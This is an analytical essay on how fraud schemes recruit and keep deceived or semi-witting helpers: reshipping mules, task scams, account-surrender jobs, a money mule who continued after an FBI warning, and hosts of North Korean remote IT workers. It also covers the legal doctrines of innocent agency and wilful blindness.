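Card thieves could tolerate a great deal of theft because the goods had cost them so little. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), Krebs's news site, gives the example of a thief who pays $10 for a card and buys $1,100 worth of goods with it. The operator takes $550 and the label costs $100. The thief sells the goods in Russia for $1,400 and makes $740. Suppose that when a mule steals the parcel, the thief loses the $10 and the label but doesn't owe the operator's fee. The thief then breaks even as long as

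740 × (1 − *p*) = 110 × *p*,

where *p* is the share of parcels stolen. This gives *p* ≈ 87%. The resale price is probably optimistic for the black market, but even at $800 the thief could lose 56% of parcels before the business stopped paying. A thief would obviously still prefer an honest mule, and would take his cards to an operator who supplied them. But with margins like these, nobody needed to make mules perfectly loyal.

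### SWAT USA

A 2023 leak from SWAT USA Drop Service, a Russia-based reshipping operation that had run under various names for almost a decade, made it possible to see whether the reshipping business had changed. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) obtained screenshots of the pages that SWAT's card thieves used, along with the operation's accounts, which the owners had kept in a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet.

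SWAT listed more than 1,200 mules in the United States. If all of them were active and each lasted a month, it would have needed over 14,000 recruits a year, nearly as many as Your Mule Cashout took on in seven years. It may have needed fewer, since the list included people who had already quit. SWAT marked mules as "Going to die" if they had left or if it was about to drop them without pay. Its two owners each made more than $100,000 in a typical month.

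Krebs called one of the mules, a young man from Maryland named Kareem, who had found the job on an online job board. Kareem had been forwarding iPads and Apple Watches for several weeks for a company calling itself CTSI. He was expecting his salary in a few days, but Krebs told him he probably wouldn't get it.

SWAT spent tens of thousands of dollars a month on regular expenses. KrebsOnSecurity lists advertising, stolen postage labels, and people who rerouted packages by phone, but no wages for mules. SWAT also paid contractors to test mules' honesty by sending them fake jewellery. A mule who stole it cost the service almost nothing and revealed himself before he could steal a laptop. The owners needed this test even though they had deceived their recruits about the whole job, which is some of the clearest evidence that deception doesn't guarantee loyalty.

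The stolen labels are a sign that the earlier ban on them had not spread to the whole trade, or had not lasted. Other practices were much the same as in 2015, including the refusal to compensate thieves for "acts of god".

Krebs also found more than four dozen other websites with the same login page, some for card thieves and some for mules. Each of the mules' sites belonged to a different invented company, so if one closed, the others could carry on. The many names probably also helped recruitment, because an unpaid mule could warn others only about a company that would soon disappear.

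The criminals treated each other differently. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) found posts on Verified, a Russian-language crime forum, showing that the owners had bought SWAT in January 2021 for 30% of its net profit over the next six months. The seller was trusting them to report the profit honestly. In October 2023, one of the owners filed a formal complaint on his favourite crime forum because he thought a rival had hacked the service and was emailing its mules and card thieves to poach them. A forum can damage the reputation of a member who cheats, which gives established criminals something like a court, but the mules had no similar protection and didn't know they needed it.

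This quarrel between competitors apparently exposed SWAT, rather than a mule going to the police. An earlier American prosecution also focused on people above the mules. *Three Defendants Extradited from Germany, Morocco and Romania to Face Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes an indictment over reshipping schemes that ran from about 2013 to 2018 and allegedly caused more than $48 million in losses. Prosecutors accused one man of setting up a site that the participants used and the other two of being card thieves. All three lived in Russia during the schemes, and police arrested them in other countries.

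### Stopping the parcels

Hao and colleagues proposed catching parcels before they left the United States, in three ways:

- **Tracking.** If someone in Russia keeps checking the progress of a parcel from Walmart to a house in California, the parcel is suspicious.
- **Labels.** Carriers could look for accounts that pay for labels used by many unrelated senders, and give each label seller a risk score.
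- **Destinations.** On the three sites with usable labels, at least 85% of parcels went to Moscow or its suburbs, so inspectors could concentrate on those addresses.

They suggested that the retailers who lost the most goods could pay for the extra inspections.

Neither the study nor KrebsOnSecurity's 2023 articles describe a trial of these measures. Similar measures had already produced mixed results. Retailers' refusal to ship to Russia created the demand for reshipping mules. Shipping companies' checks on stolen cards stopped parcels and exposed mules, but many criminals responded by buying labels through accounts that looked legitimate. Inspecting parcels by destination would have missed some, since more than 8% of site A's labels were for two towns in Delaware, where other reshipping services took over.

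All three proposals would catch parcels without changing what the mules believed. Telling recruits that they will never be paid might also work, since pay is their main reason for forwarding the goods, but the warning would have to reach a new group of people every month. In June 2026, Malwarebytes' *Beware of “Parcel Expert” job offers* (2026) still described fake employers offering easy money for repacking parcels at home.

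## Task scams and fake jobs that collect bank accounts

A *task scam* is a fake online job in which a worker completes trivial tasks and then has to pay money to release the earnings. Reshipping gangs had to worry that their mules would keep the stolen phones and laptops they were sent. Task scammers face little of that risk because they give workers almost nothing worth stealing and soon hold the workers' money.

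Other gangs use fake jobs to collect bank accounts. The applicant only has to open an account and hand over the bank card and the SIM card registered to it. The two frauds are connected because task scammers need accounts to receive their victims' money.

### From the first message to the last demand

Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, describe how a task scam usually goes. A supposed recruiter writes by text, WhatsApp or Telegram, claims to have found the person's CV on a site such as LinkedIn, and offers $250 to $500 a day for light remote work. Anyone who answers is passed to a "trainer", who spends 30 to 60 minutes helping them register on a website that imitates a well-known company. The work is mostly rating products. After 20 to 40 ratings the site shows some earnings, but the worker can't withdraw them without first depositing cryptocurrency to reach a minimum balance.

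At first the scammers return the deposits with a profit, so the worker has some reason to trust the next, larger request. Eventually the worker pays a large sum and the scammers disappear. The early payouts usually come from previous victims' money, according to the *Job Scam Fusion Cell Final Report* (2025) from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre. Sometimes no money arrives, and the commission is only a number on the website.

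Pitumpe and Rahmati say the deposits grow over weeks or months, but it can happen much faster. Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking*, a report for the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), an intergovernmental body, describe a victim in Bangladesh who thought the job was watching 75 advertisements. The scam took about five days, from 27 February to 3 March 2025:

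| Stage | Victim pays | Scammers pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 11,000 taka ($90) | 16,000 taka ($127) |
| Two larger transfers | 910,000 taka ($7,500) | Nothing |
| Fees to "unlock" the money | 1.2 million taka ($10,000) | Nothing |
| Final "clearance" fee | Refuses to pay 2.5 million taka ($20,000) | Nothing |

The scammers spent 5,000 taka (about $40) to win the victim's trust and took about 2.1 million taka ($17,000). Police later arrested four people.

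### Why workers keep paying

An honest shop could in principle protect itself from theft by asking each new cashier for a deposit and keeping it if the cashier stole. Few cashiers would agree, partly because a dishonest shop could keep the deposit anyway. Task scammers do keep it. They have no use for the ratings their workers submit, and they offer the job only to collect the deposit.

The deposit also gives the worker a reason to carry on. Suppose a worker has an amount *D* locked in the account and the scammers ask for another payment, *p*, to release everything. If the worker thinks there is a probability *q* that they will keep their word, paying is worthwhile when

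*q* × (*D* + *p*) > *p*, or *q* > *p* / (*D* + *p*).

The National Anti-Scam Centre describes an Australian woman, Sophie, who had paid about $39,000 when the scammers demanded another $20,000. By this formula, she should pay if she thinks the chance of getting all $59,000 back is more than 34%. The Bangladeshi victim had nothing locked up when the scammers first asked for money. Someone who sends 11,000 taka hoping to receive 16,000 needs to be at least 69% sure of getting it. A worker who has already paid a lot can therefore be quite suspicious and still have reason to pay more.

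The formula treats each demand as the last, though a worker who has seen several promises broken ought to expect another demand. It also ignores that losing borrowed money can be ruinous. But it does show that the worker makes the first payment out of ignorance, and that the deposit can keep the worker paying once doubts begin, whereas a money mule with the same doubts has good reason to stop.

This fits the view of Kati Daffan, an official at the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that most people who lose money to scammers are "behaving pretty rationally" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Much of what they do makes sense given their mistaken belief about whom they are dealing with.

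The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that, beyond the deposit, scammers coach workers to borrow from family, take out bank loans or draw on their pensions, and that they may threaten legal action against anyone who stops paying. Sophie received letters of demand. A fraudster can't actually take her to court, so the threats work only because she still half believes in the company.

Pitumpe and Rahmati found that the initial payments were often between $3 and $15, so the scammers would lose very little if a worker took the money and left.

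Debt also traps many of the people who carry out these scams. Some of the frauds come from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, whose operators recruit staff through fake job offers. Andriyanto and colleagues summarise interviews with 15 Indians who returned from such compounds in 2023 and 2024. They had expected customer-service or IT jobs and had gone into debt to pay recruitment fees of 50,000 to 70,000 rupees ($560 to $784). Inside, they had daily quotas, and a third reported electric shocks.

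These recruits were deceived about the job only until they arrived. Once there, they could see that the work was fraud, and the operators used debt, confiscated passports and violence to make them do it. Fifteen people who came home with official help may not be typical. Workers at one Philippine compound received about $409 a month plus food and lodging, although they weren't allowed to leave either.

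### The Anansi study

Pitumpe and Rahmati built a partly automated system, Anansi, to study task scams as they happened, without waiting for victims' reports. It posed as job seekers and followed the scammers' instructions until they demanded a deposit.

The system ran from 14 April 2025 to 31 January 2026 and collected 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers. All but 154 of the numbers came from public reporting sites, mainly the Better Business Bureau's scam tracker and a database of fraudulent texts called Smishtank. The system tried to contact every number, using large language models to write replies as invented people with consistent ages, jobs and addresses. It got answers from 1,901 numbers, about 27%. Many of the others were switched off, disconnected or landlines.

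Anansi replied to messages that scammers had sent to other people, and the scammers answered as if they had written to Anansi first. Evidently they send messages in bulk and don't keep track of who received them.

When a scammer supplied a website, Anansi registered on it and explored it, then asked customer support where to send a deposit. It stopped replying once it had a cryptocurrency address. About 89% of the scammers gave up within a day of its last reply, and about 0.5% were still writing after a month. The invented workers had never paid anything, so they had no deposit to recover and the scammers had little reason to pursue them.

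The scammers reused a great deal of material:

- **Messages.** After removing personal and brand names, Pitumpe and Rahmati found 600 copies of the same opening message. Target, Amazon and Costco were the companies that scammers impersonated most often.
- **Websites.** Twelve sites shared a single internet address in Japan, and 42 of 218 used the same homepage design. Elsewhere the total is 135 sites, and Pitumpe and Rahmati don't explain the difference.
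- **Wallets.** The system obtained 471 cryptocurrency addresses, of which 354 were different. One Ethereum address turned up nine times.

Pitumpe and Rahmati take the identical homepages as evidence of coordination, which is plausible, and KrebsOnSecurity found something similar among reshipping sites. But separate gangs that bought the same website kit would also have identical homepages. A shared wallet is better evidence, because two gangs would be unlikely to collect money in the same wallet unless they were working together or using the same money launderer.

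Pitumpe and Rahmati estimated losses by adding up the payments into the 354 addresses. They left out transfers between the addresses and payments that seemed to have been refunded, and converted the rest to dollars at the exchange rates of the time. The total was $12,283,258, about 96% of it in Ethereum. Five addresses received roughly half, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those five belonged to task scammers.

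The figure may be too low. It covers only the addresses that scammers disclosed to Anansi, which they changed often. One scammer said that each address was valid for 30 minutes. A payment was treated as refunded if a similar sum left the wallet for a different address on the same day, so stolen money that a scammer quickly moved elsewhere could be mistaken for a refund.

Other problems inflate the total. Some of the highest-earning sites imitated bitcoin-mining companies, so part of the money probably came from investment fraud. The records also go back to when each wallet was created, which may have been before the study began. The total is therefore a rough count of what these wallets received, and scaling it up to the whole industry would be a mistake.

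The study also covered only the United States, needed people to supervise the conversations and connect the stages, and couldn't show how real workers behave after they have paid. Its main advantage is that it shows what scammers do with someone who hasn't yet lost anything, which victims' reports rarely capture.

### How much people lose

The latest FTC figures, for the first half of 2025, show complaints about online job scams up 19% from the same period of 2024, with losses of almost $300 million (Merritt, 2025, *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*). Losses were more than $220 million in the first half of 2024 (FTC, 2024) and $501 million for that whole year, according to FTC data cited in McAfee's *Pay to Get Paid*.

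The FTC estimated that task scams made up nearly 40% of job-scam reports in 2024. It received about 20,000 reports of them in the first half of that year, compared with 5,000 in all of 2023 and none in 2020. Most victims of fraud never report it, so the real numbers are probably much higher. Some of the increase, though, may come from people learning what to call the scam.

Pitumpe and Rahmati cite an FTC figure of $41 million for cryptocurrency losses to job scams in the first half of 2024. That is less than a fifth of the $220 million in total losses, so even a complete count of cryptocurrency payments would miss most of the money that job scams take.

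Individual losses vary widely. The median loss to employment scams was $1,000 in a Better Business Bureau study summarised in the Northern Kentucky Tribune's *BBB study shows online employment scams are rising sharply*. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre gives an average loss of A$14,470 for 2024. Total Australian losses of A$13.7 million imply that about 950 of the more than 3,000 people who reported a job scam lost money.

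### Bank accounts sent abroad

Police in the Indian state of Punjab summoned an account holder while checking accounts that had received stolen money. She told them a suspect had promised her a job and asked her to open an account, then hand over its details and the SIM card registered to it. Andriyanto and colleagues report that the gang told unemployed young people the accounts were for their salaries. It kept their bank cards and online passwords, and sold complete access to the accounts to fraudsters in the Philippines. Couriers carried the SIM cards and bank cards to Manila in the seams of T-shirts.

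The woman's part in the fraud was brief. The fraudsters in Punjab could log in to the account and move the money themselves, whereas Your Mule Cashout relied on its mules to forward each payment. They needed her name and identity papers to pass the bank's checks, but after that they didn't need her to be loyal or even competent.

The account was still legally hers, so she could presumably have gone to a branch with her identity papers and emptied or closed it. Handing over the SIM card made this less likely. Indian banks normally send security codes and alerts to the registered phone, so the fraudsters could approve transfers and she might not learn that any money had arrived. The fraudsters also had little reason to leave money in the account. In another Indian case, involving 312 accounts, the operators moved deposits on within 10 to 20 minutes.

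It isn't clear how much of the Punjab money went through job applicants' accounts. Andriyanto and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same investigation in two case studies, but the details differ. In one, 18 accounts belonging to people from three districts carried about 29.9 million rupees ($330,000) between February and June 2025. The Week's *New cyber scam warning* (2026) repeats this version. In the other, the arrested suspects had opened 18 accounts in their own names. If that is correct, the account holders knew what the accounts were for, and the woman is the only clear example of a job seeker whose account the police traced.

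Some of the SIM cards came through an unauthorised drug treatment centre run by one of the suspects. The gang paid addicts there 500 rupees ($6) each to buy SIM cards in their own names. This took little effort, and the addicts may have guessed that it wasn't innocent.

Much of the money came from other fake jobs. Members of the gang posed as human resources staff at well-known companies and charged applicants for "processing" or "document verification". So one job seeker's account could receive the fee another had paid for a job that didn't exist. Similar recruitment happens in the United States, where the Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* warns of jobs that involve little more than moving money or packages, or opening accounts.

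### Who is a victim and who is an agent

Task workers and people who surrender bank accounts have both believed in a false job, but only some of them help the hidden employer to commit fraud:

| Person | What the scheme gets | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Task worker who pays deposits | The worker's own money | Victim |
| Task worker who passes on other people's money | A way to move stolen money | Victim and unwitting agent |
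| Applicant who surrenders an account | A name, an account and a phone number | Unwitting agent |
| Person paid to buy a SIM card | A phone number in someone else's name | Agent, possibly a suspicious one |

Task workers don't know the real nature of their tasks. Nobody uses the ratings they give, which exist only to make the deposit seem reasonable. But some workers like YouTube videos or follow links to app stores, and those clicks could benefit somebody. Together these made up about a third of the tasks that Anansi received, although Pitumpe and Rahmati found no sign that scammers made money from them.

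Task scams use mule accounts. In Rajasthan, Indian investigators examined 1,248 suspicious accounts and found that victims of task and investment scams were depositing money into accounts that people had opened "under false pretexts". Sinar Daily's *Part-time job scam cases up 146 per cent, losses exceed RM200 million* reports that Malaysian victims also paid into mule accounts. But neither source describes the account holders as task workers. In the case with 312 accounts, the gang had recruited several of the holders from drug treatment centres and poor neighbourhoods.

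Some task workers handle small amounts of other victims' money. If an early payout came from a previous victim and the worker pays it back in as a deposit, the worker has passed on stolen money. But this is of little use as money laundering. The Bangladeshi victim received 16,000 taka and paid in about 2.1 million, so even if the whole payout was stolen, it was less than 1% of what the scammers got back.

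Scammers already help task workers set up bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and could ask them to receive a larger payment for a supposed colleague. AARP warns that money passing through a mule's account may come from other targets of the same scam. Pitumpe and Rahmati suggest that scammers may make the early payouts from mules' accounts because services such as Coinbase require proof of identity, but scammers could also pass those checks with stolen or forged documents.

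Neither they nor Andriyanto and colleagues estimate how often task workers become mules. In the APG's survey, 76% of the 17 governments that replied named mule accounts as a way of laundering money from scam centres, but that doesn't show who owned the accounts. Banks could help estimate this by checking how many of the mules they identify had also reported losing money to a task scam.

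## Recruits who knew part of the truth: a warned money mule and the hosts of North Korean remote workers

Samuel Marcus, a logistics specialist at the US Department of Defense, fell for an online romance fraud and then became a money mule for the people who had deceived him. According to prosecutors, he continued after FBI agents told him that the money was stolen. He pleaded guilty to money laundering in July 2026.

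Other Americans helped foreign IT workers get jobs under false identities. They knew about the fraud, but most apparently didn't know that the wages were going to North Korea. In both cases the recruits knew they were doing something illegal, so the hidden employer couldn't rely on them to believe the job was honest.

### What Marcus knew, and when

The fraudsters worked from Nigeria under names including "Rachel Jude" and "Ned McMurray". They deceived Marcus in late 2022 and early 2023 and used him as a mule from about July 2023 to December 2025. Other victims sent money to his accounts, and he converted it into cryptocurrency or moved it abroad. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he operated more than a dozen bank accounts and had more than 100 credit and debit cards when agents came to arrest him.

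Prosecutors originally charged Marcus with eight counts, with a maximum of 100 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Defense Employee Indicted for Moonlighting as a Money Mule*. He pleaded not guilty, but in July he pleaded guilty to one count of concealment money laundering, which carries up to 20 years. The court scheduled his sentencing for 16 October 2026.

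The plea doesn't confirm everything that prosecutors have said about him. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Department of Defense Employee Pleads Guilty to Laundering Millions of Dollars*, the word "admitted" applies to his having been a victim and then knowingly working for the same group. The other claims have weaker support:

| Stage | What Marcus knew or did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Was deceived by a romance fraud | Admitted |
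| From about July 2023 | Knowingly worked for the people who had deceived him | Admitted |
| Date unclear | Called his contacts "scammers" in his own messages | Prosecutors' claim when they charged him |
| 2025 | Heard from FBI agents that the money was stolen | Prosecutors state it as fact |
| After the warning | Went on moving money | Prosecutors state it as fact |
| Date unclear | Told the fraudsters who an FBI agent was | Prosecutors' claim when they charged him |

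To convict someone of money laundering, American prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the money came from some kind of serious crime, though the defendant need not have known which one. Marcus has admitted that he knowingly worked for the fraudsters, so the FBI's warning matters less to his guilt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Defense Department employee pleaded guilty to laundering money* (2026) reports that prosecutors thought he knew partly because the same people had targeted him first.

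Marcus kept working as a mule after the FBI contradicted the false story he had been told, which suggests that his loyalty did not depend on believing it. He had apparently stopped believing the story long before and continued for some other reason.

Money is one possibility. The Washington Times reports that he received flat fees or a share of some payments, and *Montgomery County man arrested for alleged role in Nigerian scam* (Hunt, 2026) describes the share as small. Prosecutors haven't published a total. In one alleged transaction, about $200,000 arrived from another mule in July 2024, and the account was used to buy about $190,000 of cryptocurrency over the next ten months. If Marcus kept the difference, he made about 5%, but it could equally have gone elsewhere.

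Affection for "Rachel Jude" is a less likely explanation, at least by the end, because prosecutors said that his web searches and conversations suggested he had thought about killing the scammers' children. They also said he had brain damage, which may have affected his judgement. He may have hoped to recover whatever he had lost in the romance fraud, as task-scam victims hope to recover their deposits, but no published account mentions this.

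He also had his own crimes to hide. When the FBI spoke to him in 2025, he had been laundering money for at least eighteen months, so going to the authorities would have meant confessing. A mafioso who informs on an associate runs a similar risk, because each knows about the other's violence. An innocent mule who gets the same warning can cooperate at much less risk.

Knowing the truth also made Marcus more useful. Prosecutors say he lied to banks and investigators and sent false invoices to make the transfers look legitimate, which an innocent mule would have no reason to do. He lasted nearly two and a half years, whereas the reshipping site with the best records dropped its mules after about a month. But Marcus isn't a typical mule, because prosecutors are much more likely to charge someone who ignores a warning than someone who stops.

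### How much British mules know

Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six former mules for a 2024 report from the University of Central Lancashire and the anti-fraud organisation We Fight Fraud. They also used the credit-data company Experian's analysis of about 72,000 mule accounts. The researchers found that friends "often" recruited mules, but gave no percentage for this or for how many mules were deceived. The account records cover the holders' age, income and credit, but not what they believed.

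The interviewees differed in how much they knew. Adam lived in a damp caravan and needed about £500 for his car when he answered an advertisement on social media. The recruiter told him the job was "proper". Adam was suspicious and asked where the money came from. The recruiter said that it came from offshore accounts and that he had used his own accounts too often, which was just enough to keep Adam involved. Adam told the interviewers that he hadn't thought it was laundering "as such", but that he should have noticed the red flags.

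The gang had recruited Adam by deceiving him, but it threatened him when he later disputed a payment it had made from his PayPal account and tried to get his money back. A gang member rang him, accused him of betraying their trust and said he knew where Adam lived.

Others trusted a friend rather than a company. A mule called Rich assumed he would be fine because he knew the people involved from school. Another, Simon, had seen the scheme work for a friend and thought going through someone he knew would protect him. Knowing someone involved made the scheme seem safe, as the employment test and contract did at Your Mule Cashout, and nobody had to invent an employer.

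Kingston and colleagues conclude that even mules who suspect wrongdoing don't fully understand what they are involved in, and should be treated as victims of exploitation. But six people explaining their own past offences have an obvious reason to play down what they knew. In the report's foreword, Andy McDonald, a former head of the Metropolitan Police fraud squad, suggests many of today's mules know they are involved in crime but consider it fairly minor. Both views could be right, since someone can know that lending out a bank account is against the rules without knowing that the maximum sentence for money laundering is 14 years.

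In one exercise, researchers sent mock recruitment messages to 30 students, and 20 supplied the information requested. After the students watched a film about money mules, only two supplied it in a second exercise. There was no comparison group, and falling for the first message may have taught the students as much as the film did. Supplying the information also doesn't mean a student would have agreed to launder money.

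The mules received £25 to £250 per transaction, if they received anything. One man, who lived on state benefits and had impaired cognitive skills, moved four payments of £5,000 and got roughly £25 to £30 for each, or about 0.5%. He lost his bank account, so he could no longer receive benefits. Experian found that 15% of identified mules, about 11,000 people, no longer had an active current account. More than half had poor or very poor credit, but Experian used their current credit profiles, so bad credit could be a result of being a mule as well as a reason for becoming one.

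Few mules go to prison. Kingston and colleagues say a mule is more likely to have their account closed and get a letter from the police telling them to stop.

### What a warning letter changes

In 2024, American agencies served about 2,970 warning letters and charged just over 20 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*. The agencies use the letters to warn mules who may be unwitting that they are helping fraudsters, and to describe what may happen if they continue.

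A warning letter doesn't make a mule's earlier transfers criminal, because his guilt depends on what he knew at the time. But if he sends more money after receiving it, he will find it much harder to claim ignorance. Prosecutors can show the jury a document that stated where the money came from, instead of having to infer his knowledge from things like strange instructions or unexplained payments. He could still argue that he never read the letter, or that his handler persuaded him it was fake.

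The letter should also change what the mule expects to gain. Suppose the mule earns $500 for forwarding $10,000, and being prosecuted would be as bad for the mule as losing $100,000. A mule who believes the job is honest sees no risk and forwards the money, but one who has read the letter should refuse if the chance of prosecution is more than 0.5%.

It is hard to estimate the chance that a mule who ignores a warning letter will later be charged, because the U.S. Department of Justice doesn't give that figure. The number of people charged in 2024 was about 0.7% of the number who got letters, but these were mostly different people. The department also doesn't say how many recipients stopped. That figure would be particularly useful, because if ignorance is what keeps mules working, nearly all of them should quit when they get the letter.

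### Innocent agents and wilful blindness

When someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the law can treat the act as if the person who used them had done it. Lawyers call the unwitting person an *innocent agent*. US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so a fraudster can't escape a laundering charge just because a deceived employee made the transfer.

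The classic example is the English case *R v Michael* (1840). A mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse thought the baby didn't need medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

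The nurse also shows how an unwitting agent can fail without being disloyal. She didn't know that the mother badly wanted the baby to have the contents of the bottle, so she saw no harm in leaving it on a shelf. The mother couldn't explain why it mattered without giving away the plan.

An agent is innocent in this sense only if they lack the knowledge or intention that the crime requires. The same question arose when two women stood trial in Malaysia for killing Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. An agent who knows enough can be guilty alongside the person who used them, so courts need a rule for people who could easily have found out the truth but deliberately avoided it.

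The US Supreme Court set out such a rule in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court held that wilful blindness has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact is true.
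2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning that it is true.

The maker of the copied fryer met both requirements. This was a patent case, but the Court took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law, where it can substitute for actual knowledge. Criminal courts have since applied the same test.

The second requirement excludes many careless people. A reshipping mule who notices that the parcels are addressed to strangers and thinks no more of it may be reckless or foolish, but hasn't done anything to avoid the truth. Rich's case is harder. After his bank flagged a payment, he hid the bank's letters in his bed and didn't look at them again. That can't show what he knew when he first handed over his account. But if he had gone on moving money afterwards, a prosecutor could have argued that he left the letters unopened because he had a good idea what they said.

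### What drug couriers know

Prosecutors seldom have direct evidence of what a courier was thinking, so they might ask an expert witness what couriers generally know. The Supreme Court considered the admissibility of such testimony in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the case of the driver who said she didn't know about the methamphetamine in her car doors.

In federal criminal trials, an expert can't give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. Andrew Flood, the Homeland Security agent, had testified that in most circumstances drivers know they are carrying drugs. Six justices found this acceptable because he was talking about most couriers, not about Diaz, and the jury could still decide that she was an exception. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought the distinction made little sense, since a jury is told what people like Diaz know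 in order to show it what Diaz knew. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the majority, noted that defendants can use this kind of expert evidence too.

The dissent has a point about how such evidence might influence a jury. Suppose 95% of drivers caught with drugs know about them. A jury that relied on this alone would convict everyone, including the five drivers in every hundred who didn't know. The percentage may still be worth considering alongside other evidence.

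Officials send thousands of letters to money mules who may not know that they are helping criminals. They seem to start from a different assumption than Flood, who assumed that a driver usually knows. The difference may be reasonable if, as Flood argued, traffickers can't rely on an ignorant driver to deliver a valuable load.

Under federal law, a drug courier who knows the load is some illegal drug can also be guilty without knowing which one, for example if the courier thought it was marijuana and it was methamphetamine. Similarly, the Americans who helped North Korean IT workers could be guilty of fraud without knowing whom it served.

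### The hosts of North Korean IT workers

North Korea sends thousands of skilled IT workers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to get remote jobs with Western companies. Sanctions bar American firms from hiring them, so the workers use false, stolen or borrowed identities. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) cites UN estimates that the scheme earns up to $600 million a year and helps pay for nuclear weapons.

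A company that hires one of these workers usually sends a laptop to an American address. Someone there, the host, plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be in the United States. A home with many such laptops is called a *laptop farm*.

Alexander Travis (then a serving US soldier), Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay looked after laptops for foreign workers and let the workers apply for jobs in the three men's names. All three pleaded guilty in a federal court in Georgia in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* describes how they helped the workers pass employers' checks, with Travis and Salazar going to drug tests in person. The men must have realised that the employers were being deceived.

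The three men knew that the workers were outside the United States, but the U.S. Department of Justice doesn't claim they knew the workers were North Korean. The department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* quotes the local US attorney, who called the workers "likely North Korean" when the men were sentenced in March 2026. If prosecutors still said "likely" after an FBI investigation, it is quite believable that the hosts didn't know.

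Prosecutors did not have to prove that they did, because the charge was conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which depends on deceiving the employers, regardless of where the money goes.

Kejia Wang is the clearest example of a host who did know. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleged in an indictment that he and another man, Zhenxing Wang, both knew the workers were abroad and using false identities, but that only Kejia Wang knew they were working for North Korea. He travelled to China twice in 2023 and met people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

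Minh Vong, a Maryland man, is harder to classify. He took jobs with at least 13 companies and let a man in Shenyang, China, do the work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, Vong knew his contact was "in China next to North Korea", and the contact's messages suggest he was probably North Korean. But Vong could have known where the man lived without knowing whom he worked for, since millions of Chinese people live near that border.

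### Christina Chapman and her assistants

Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, told the FBI she had no idea that North Korea was involved. Her messages, which appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, show in unusual detail what a host did know. She later pleaded guilty to charges connected with the scheme.

In March 2020, someone contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company that placed foreign IT workers. By November 2022, she was helping one worker invent a story to explain the criminal record of the man whose identity he was using. The worker told her that his real name was Chinese. In August 2023, she asked the workers to find someone else to fill in their employment forms because she could go to "FEDERAL PRISON" for falsifying them, but she offered to keep sending the forms.

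All this shows that she knew about the fraud and understood the risk. The evidence that she knew about North Korea is much weaker. Gerut reports that she sent 35 packages to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, but she could also have seen a Chinese address and a Chinese name and believed she was working for Chinese people. Under the *Global-Tech* test, prosecutors would have had to show that she thought North Korea was probably involved and took steps to avoid finding out. In the sentencing memo, they argued instead that the harm was serious whatever she knew.

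Chapman did not tell her own assistants that the remote workers used other people's identities. In September 2023 a worker asked her to collect an identity badge from an aerospace and defence company. She said she would send an assistant, but noted that her assistants "don't know that you guys use 'borrowed identities'". When the worker confirmed that the badge was in someone else's name, she complained that he was asking her to involve an assistant in something illegal. Three weeks later she received $200 in connection with the errand.

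An assistant who collected the badge without knowing this would be an innocent agent, and the law could treat the errand as Chapman's own act. The employers were unwitting too. Prosecutors accused the conspirators of causing companies to send false information to the government more than 100 times through the system that checks whether new employees may work in the United States.

### Why these recruits were paid

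The hosts got paid, whereas the mules at Your Mule Cashout reportedly got nothing and most reshipping mules were dropped before payday. But the rates varied enormously:

| Host | Pay | Money the scheme earned | Pay as a share | Knew about North Korea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phagnasay | at least $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% | Not claimed |
| Salazar | at least $4,500 | $409,876 | 1.1% | Not claimed |
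| Travis | at least $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% | Not claimed |
| Chapman | $176,850 | $17.1 million | 1% | Denied it |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | nearly $700,000 | more than $5 million | about 14% | Kejia Wang did |

The three men in Georgia received about $59,000 of the $1.28 million in salaries, or 4.6%. That is slightly less than the 5% that Musienko's front companies offered money mules, who were supposed to think the job was legal. Knowing about the fraud evidently didn't allow the three men to charge much more. The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers* gives the amounts earned in each man's name but doesn't explain why Travis received so much more than the others.

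The workers probably had to pay their hosts something because, unlike reshipping gangs, they couldn't easily replace their helpers every month. A remote worker whose host unplugs the laptop may lose the job, and Phagnasay's name alone was in use at ten companies. The hosts also knew their employer was dishonest, so they had less reason than a deceived employee to wait for wages. Chapman charged monthly fees and added her expenses to the invoices.

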